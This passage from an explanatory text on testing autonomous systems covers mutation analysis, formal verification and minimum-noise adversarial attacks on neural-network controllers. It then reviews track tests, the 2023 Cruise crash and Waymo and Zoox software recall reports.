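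Testers can plant known faults in the program they care about and see whether their tests find them. They make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a "less than" turned into a "greater than", and count how many of the changes their tests detect. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of undetected changes is the best available guide to the defects that remain after testing. It describes this measure as ordinal, meaning that it can rank programs by how many defects they probably contain but can't estimate the number. The method also exposes weak checks for failure, because a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss a change that makes the program return a wrong answer.

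A neural network has no lines of code to alter in this way, but researchers can plant a weakness through training. Shi and colleagues trained a walking robot only against pushes from roughly ahead and behind, which left it weak on both sides. They could therefore tell that an adversary that exploited only one side had missed a weakness. Planting many weaknesses of different sizes would let researchers measure what share of them a given adversary finds, though it would reveal little about weaknesses of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

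### Proofs about a single decision

Verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every case in a stated set. In the simplest case, the set contains inputs to a network, and the proof shows that none of them leads to a forbidden output. If an input does lead to one, most tools return that input.

Many networks consist of units that pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a solver can check it exactly. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns, so a practical tool has to rule out large groups of them at once. The general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

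In 2017, Katz and colleagues used this approach on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers had trained 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, to imitate a large lookup table of advice. One rule Katz and colleagues checked was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Their tool proved most of the rules, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few.

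A successful proof of this kind rules out every violation of the stated rule on the stated inputs, including those the adversary could have produced but didn't try. But each of these rules concerns one piece of advice at one moment. A network could obey all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually acceptable decisions.

### The least noise that causes a failure

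Researchers have extended such proofs to whole episodes by combining a verification tool with a tree search. The method finds how large the errors in a controller's sensor readings must be to make it fail from a given start. The controller must choose from a short list of actions. At each state, the tool finds the smallest sensor error that would make the network choose each action. This error is zero only for the action the network would choose with accurate readings. The algorithm then grows a tree of possible episodes, always extending the branch that needs the smallest error.

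The noise a path requires is the largest error at any of its steps. If one path to a crash needs errors of 0.4% and 0.1%, and another needs 0.3% and 0.5%, the first requires 0.4% and the second 0.5%. The algorithm always extends the branch that requires the least noise, so the first crash it reaches is the one that requires the least. Smaller errors can't cause a failure from that start within the time limit, apart from a small tolerance in the calculation.

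The result provides a correct answer to compare adversaries with, which testers normally lack. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the proven minimum noise for a successful attack from one starting state was 1.6% of each sensor's range. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65%, although it needed 2.5% to succeed every time. Two simpler attacks first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who used only those two would have concluded that the controller tolerates about eight times as much noise as it does.

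For a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, errors of less than 1% of each sensor's range were enough to cause a collision. No single bad reading was sufficient, and most of the paths to collision needed errors at more than three-quarters of the steps. This is consistent with small errors building up in a closed loop, and checking one decision at a time would not have shown that buildup.

The guarantee applies to only one starting state. When the researchers searched over many starts, they used an ordinary optimiser, which gives no guarantee. They also capped the pole-balancing episodes at 15 steps to keep the search tree small. The method needs a short list of actions, so they replaced the continuous rudder and throttle of one aircraft controller with 16 combinations. When they tested the original controller with the noise that had made this version crash, no trial ended in a collision.

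### Proving that a controller fails

A proof can also confirm a failure. A simulated failure might come from rounding errors, and a run that seems unable to recover might recover just after the simulation stops. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) used proofs to rule out both possibilities for controllers in two standard tasks: swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart.

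They began with a search, in which an evolutionary optimiser looked for starts that led to the worst scores. They then checked whether the resulting motion lay close to a periodic orbit, a cycle that returns exactly to its starting point and so repeats for ever. The proof treats an orbit as the solution of an equation and asks whether a correction step, similar to Newton's method for finding roots, must converge on an exact solution. If Y bounds the size of the first correction and Z bounds how much of an error each step leaves, with Z below 1, then an exact orbit lies within

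$$\frac{Y}{1-Z}$$

of the approximate one, provided that the bound Z holds that far out. With Y at 10⁻⁸ and Z at 0.5, for example, the true orbit is within 2 × 10⁻⁸. To rule out rounding errors, the computer does the arithmetic with intervals that are certain to contain the true values.

The controllers were a deep network, a small network with ten hidden units, and several short formulas, including one that other researchers had published as a readable substitute for a network. Cyranka and colleagues tested each controller in the simulator used for training and in a second simulator that differed only in how it computes motion from one time step to the next. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative.

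| Pendulum controller | Average, training simulator | Average, other simulator | Worst run found, other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −5,391 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −747 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −401 |

In the training simulator, the three perform nearly the same on average. In the other simulator, the formula often left the pendulum swinging round without ever settling upright. Cyranka and colleagues proved that such orbits exist, including in both kinds of simulator at four much smaller time steps. Smaller steps follow the true motion more closely, so crude simulation didn't create the fault and, if anything, the original simulator had hidden it.

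An engineer can read the formula, which sets the force from the pendulum's angle and speed. It divides by the cosine of the angle, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, and this suggests a possible cause of the bad orbits. Cyranka and colleagues therefore built formulas without division and proved that these had bad orbits too. One of their formulas had a run that scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, or −π² per step, which is the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down and never moves.

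They conclude that simpler controllers have more persistent failures, contrary to the hope that a short formula would be easier to trust. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of controllers in two small tasks. They also derived the simple controllers by imitating the deep network and then tuning for average score, which might cause failures for reasons other than simplicity. The ranking wasn't consistent either. On the cart, the small network's worst run in one simulator was far worse than the formula's, and the deep network, which did well at the original time step, had a disastrous run when the step was halved.

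They also did not prove that the deep network is free of bad orbits on the pendulum. Their search found no stable ones, but it could have missed some. On the cart, they did prove that the deep network has periodic orbits, but these were small wobbles near the upright position.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof removes the doubt about the optimiser, but someone still has to define the set of situations and what counts as failure, and either definition can leave out a real failure. The set is easy to define for noise, because "each reading may be wrong by up to 1%" describes it completely. It is much harder to define for traffic. Kang and colleagues described each driving test with 66 numbers and judged it impractical to work out directly which combinations were possible, because that depends on too many unstated constraints. They instead checked whether another policy could complete the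 test.

Images are harder still, because the set of images that is convenient for a proof can be almost unrelated to the set the controller will receive. A proof that a taxiing aircraft stays on course when each pixel changes by up to 2% would cover a vast number of images, almost none of which a camera would ever take. It wouldn't cover the aircraft's own shadow, which changes some pixels by much more and caused failures in the tests by Fremont and colleagues.

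The proof also holds only for its model of the world. The results for the pendulum depended on how the simulator advanced time, and the minimum-noise attack on an aircraft controller failed against the version with continuous controls. A physical machine differs even more from any simulator because of friction, delay and wear. A prover can treat these differences as further disturbances, but the proof becomes harder because it must cover a larger set of them.

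Long episodes are hard to prove things about, even when the model is exact. Suppose a proof encloses the possible states in a square, and each step of the motion turns that square by 45 degrees. If the proof then encloses the result in a new upright square, the sides become 1.41 times as long. After ten steps they are 32 times as long, although the true set of states hasn't grown. This is called the wrapping effect, and it prevented Cyranka and colleagues from proving how badly the deep network, which had two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, scored in its worst runs on the cart.

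Those networks are much smaller than the ones that control the robots most in need of a guarantee. A single layer of OpenVLA has 4,096 values. A tool that could handle a network of that size would still need a description of every kitchen or street the robot might enter. For such controllers, proofs are more practical for small parts of the system, such as a simple backup controller or a check that limits each command, while search has to test the whole system.

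## Road vehicles: track tests and deployment records

A simulated crash matters to engineers only if a real car might crash in the same way. Few researchers have checked whether real cars do, because the test requires a real car, a closed road and a target that is safe to hit.

### Replaying simulated failures on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made the comparison with a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu that detects obstacles with neural networks. The researchers built a detailed copy of a Californian test site in a simulator and studied one situation there, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian starts across the road, hesitates and then walks on. They could vary when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how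 long the pause lasted.

The researchers simulated 1,294 randomly chosen combinations. They counted an episode as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of cases. At that rate, random testing on the track would have taken about 50 runs to find one failure. Eight people took half a day to set up the track and another half day to complete about 25 runs, so choosing the cases in simulation saved a lot of work.

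They took seven cases to the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and repeated each case several times.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe settings | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe settings all round | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The outcomes therefore agreed in 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe cases and 14 of 15 runs of the safe ones. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast, but eight runs are too few to measure the agreement well. If we treat the runs as independent, the true share of unsafe cases that transfer could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

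The exception among the safe cases was a near miss, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the two cases that the researchers had picked as robustly safe. But similar settings had led to failures, and those failures were a better warning of the near miss than the simulated distance was.

Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulator and track by simulating four track runs five times each, using the settings that had actually occurred. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11 on a scale that combines errors in metres and seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. The researchers concluded that the simulator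 was good enough for choosing tests but not for guaranteeing anything about the real car.

The simulator can also match the outcome of a track test without reproducing the mistake that caused it. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run with the same settings, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going first. This kind of switching probably caused four of the six unsafe track runs. In the remaining unsafe run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

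The comparison covers only failures that the track equipment could reproduce. The simulations also produced unsafe episodes in which the pedestrian set off late, but these were harder to stage, so nobody knows whether they would have happened on the track.

### Training the surrounding traffic

A test with one hesitant pedestrian searches a very small space of disturbances. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained the other cars on the road to challenge the vehicle under test. These cars mostly drive like the people in recorded traffic, but at chosen moments they make a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

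Learning when to do so is hard because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. If only 10 steps in a 10,000-step drive affect safety, the other 9,990 add noise to the training but almost no information. The researchers removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reweighted the crashes, as in importance sampling, to estimate the natural crash rate.

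They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, so a test that would normally take 100 million miles would need between 1,000 and 100,000 miles. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the traffic model, and it leaves out dangers that the surrounding cars can't create, such as a flooded road.

The researchers also drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, while a simulator generated the surrounding traffic and fed it to the car as augmented reality. The car's motion and the road were real, but the trial couldn't test whether the car's sensors would have recognised real traffic. The trial estimated a crash rate, whereas the experiment with the pedestrian dummy checked whether particular simulated crashes happen again in reality.

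### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis of the crash that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering firm.

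Exponent traced the second movement to a rare combination of errors. The car's software used the positions of nearby objects just before contact to determine where an impact had occurred. The pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software registered an impact to the side of the car. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

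If either the impact detection or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. A tester who checked them one at a time might never have seen the car drag anyone. Similarly, the walking robot in Shi and colleagues' tests fell only when the adversary combined disturbances.

The first impact is more disputed. Exponent's summary suggests that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the other driver's collision with her, and Exponent found that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it. The other driver hit her 2.9 seconds before the impact, and the Cruise car sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before it. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent review of the evidence, Koopman (2024) argues that the car had time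 to stop. Its software had predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that a car with the new version would have stayed still, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). Cruise estimated that the old impact-detection system could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a tester who drove a million ordinary miles would have had at most a 10% chance of seeing such a collision.

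### Three recalls at Waymo

US companies must report safety defects in their vehicles to the same regulator. When the defect is in a robotaxi's software, the "recall" is usually an update that the company installs on its own fleet. The reports are short and the companies write them themselves, but they give dates and some account of what went wrong.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo car predicted its motion wrongly and hit it, and then the second did too. Nobody was hurt. Waymo began updating its cars nine days later and described such encounters as exceptionally rare. But when one occurs, every car with the same software may make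 the same mistake, so failures within a fleet aren't independent.

In the second case, an update caused the problem. Waymo's cars have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but they are also designed not to obstruct buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as being in its way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company's own monitoring detected the first known event in September. Engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction in November.

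The rule about not obstructing buses was already in the software, so the software could have passed a test of that rule alone. A natural way to look for such side effects is to run the old and new versions through the same encounters, as differential adaptive stress testing does. Waymo does not report whether it ran that comparison or whether its test encounters included school buses.

In the third case, Waymo made more than one correction. On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the fleet learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction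 zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car may be inside one.

The April measures dealt with planned closures that the company could learn about in advance. In May, the cars had to recognise a construction zone from the cones in front of them and weigh it against other dangers. The two sets of events needed different repairs, although they look alike in a list of failures.

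### Had the companies already found these failures?

A failure on the road doesn't show that the company's tests missed the problem, because its engineers may have found it and not yet fixed it.

Waymo discussed with the regulator 16 collisions between its cars and chains, gates and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company's internal safety processes had already identified the weakness, and that updates were in progress, when the regulator opened its investigation in May 2024. Some of the collisions happened after the investigation opened. Waymo does not say whether it first learned of the weakness from a simulation or from a collision, so the example shows only that a company can know of a failure before the public does.

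Another case shows that a simulator can help engineers study a known failure. In April 2025, a driverless Zoox car in Las Vegas approached a car that was creeping out of a driveway. The Zoox car predicted with high confidence that the other car would pull out in front of it, but the other car stopped, and the two collided. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), simulation and analysis had confirmed within two days that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour. Zoox therefore resumed driverless service on slower roads while it prepared an update.

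Zoox could simulate the problem two days after the crash, but this does not show that it could have found the problem beforehand. When the engineers ran the simulation, they had a recording of the other car's movements, so they knew which movements to simulate. An earlier search would have had to discover those movements among many others. The company may also have adjusted the simulator after the crash.

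Cruise's *Why We Do AV Recalls* describes a similar use of simulation after one of its cars hit a bus. The company investigated whether the problem was widespread or arose only from a very unusual starting situation, and concluded from its data and simulations that it was exceptionally rare. That conclusion depends on whether the simulations varied the conditions that mattered.

Engineers' views of what could plausibly happen may also limit a search. After the San Francisco crash, according to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He argues that what developers consider reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. A team that dismisses such a case might well leave it out of its disturbance space. But these remarks came after the crash, so they don't show what Cruise had simulated before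 it.

### How companies generate scenarios

Companies have published more about their methods than about the failures they found. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its software against dangerous moves by other road users. Waymo collects situations from records of human driving and crashes, from its own test driving and from experts who know the system. It then runs the software through these situations in simulation and compares the software's performance with that of a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver.

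The researchers report that this collection converges on a representative set of situations for the area where the cars operate. All the sources could still share a gap, and outsiders can't look for one because the collection is not public. The method also focuses on conflicts that other road users start, so it doesn't cover some of the failures described here, such as Waymo's cars driving on past a school bus, which no other driver caused.

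In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator that generates camera and laser-sensor data for events as unlikely as meeting a tornado or an elephant on the road. It could produce scenes that the company's cars have never recorded, but it could also produce false failures, as the world models tested by Shi, Liang and colleagues did. A demonstration with a simulated elephant does not show which scenes Waymo has tested its software on or how often the software failed.

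### The standard's "unknown hazardous" scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A vehicle may be dangerous because its designers specified the wrong behaviour for a situation, or because its sensors and software can't handle the situation. The standard's term for either weakness is "functional insufficiency". Koopman applies the term to the Cruise crash, where Exponent found no sign of a hardware or software fault that could have contributed.

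The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. When developers know about a hazardous scenario, they can change the design or keep the vehicle out of those conditions. They first have to discover the unknown hazardous scenarios, and they use searches, random simulations and long test drives to do so.

The standard requires developers to set a limit for acceptable risk in advance, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is below it, and keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are in use. They don't have to show that the unknown hazardous group is empty, which no amount of testing could do. Evidence from clean test miles is still subject to the 3/n rule.

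Engineers can move a scenario into the known group before they understand it. In late 2025, Zoox identified 62 cases in which its cars had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes, including double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. The first software update addressed only some of these causes.

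Keeping the vehicle out of a known hazard can be quicker than repairing the software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted service the same day at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

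Two months later, a Zoox car drove into thick smoke at the scene of a fire, braked hard and stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes this as the only event of this kind the company has experienced. Zoox released an update within four weeks. Böhme's estimates of what remains undiscovered rely on such one-off events, but applying the estimates to a robotaxi fleet would require the miles driven and a full record of failures sorted by type, which the recall reports don't contain.
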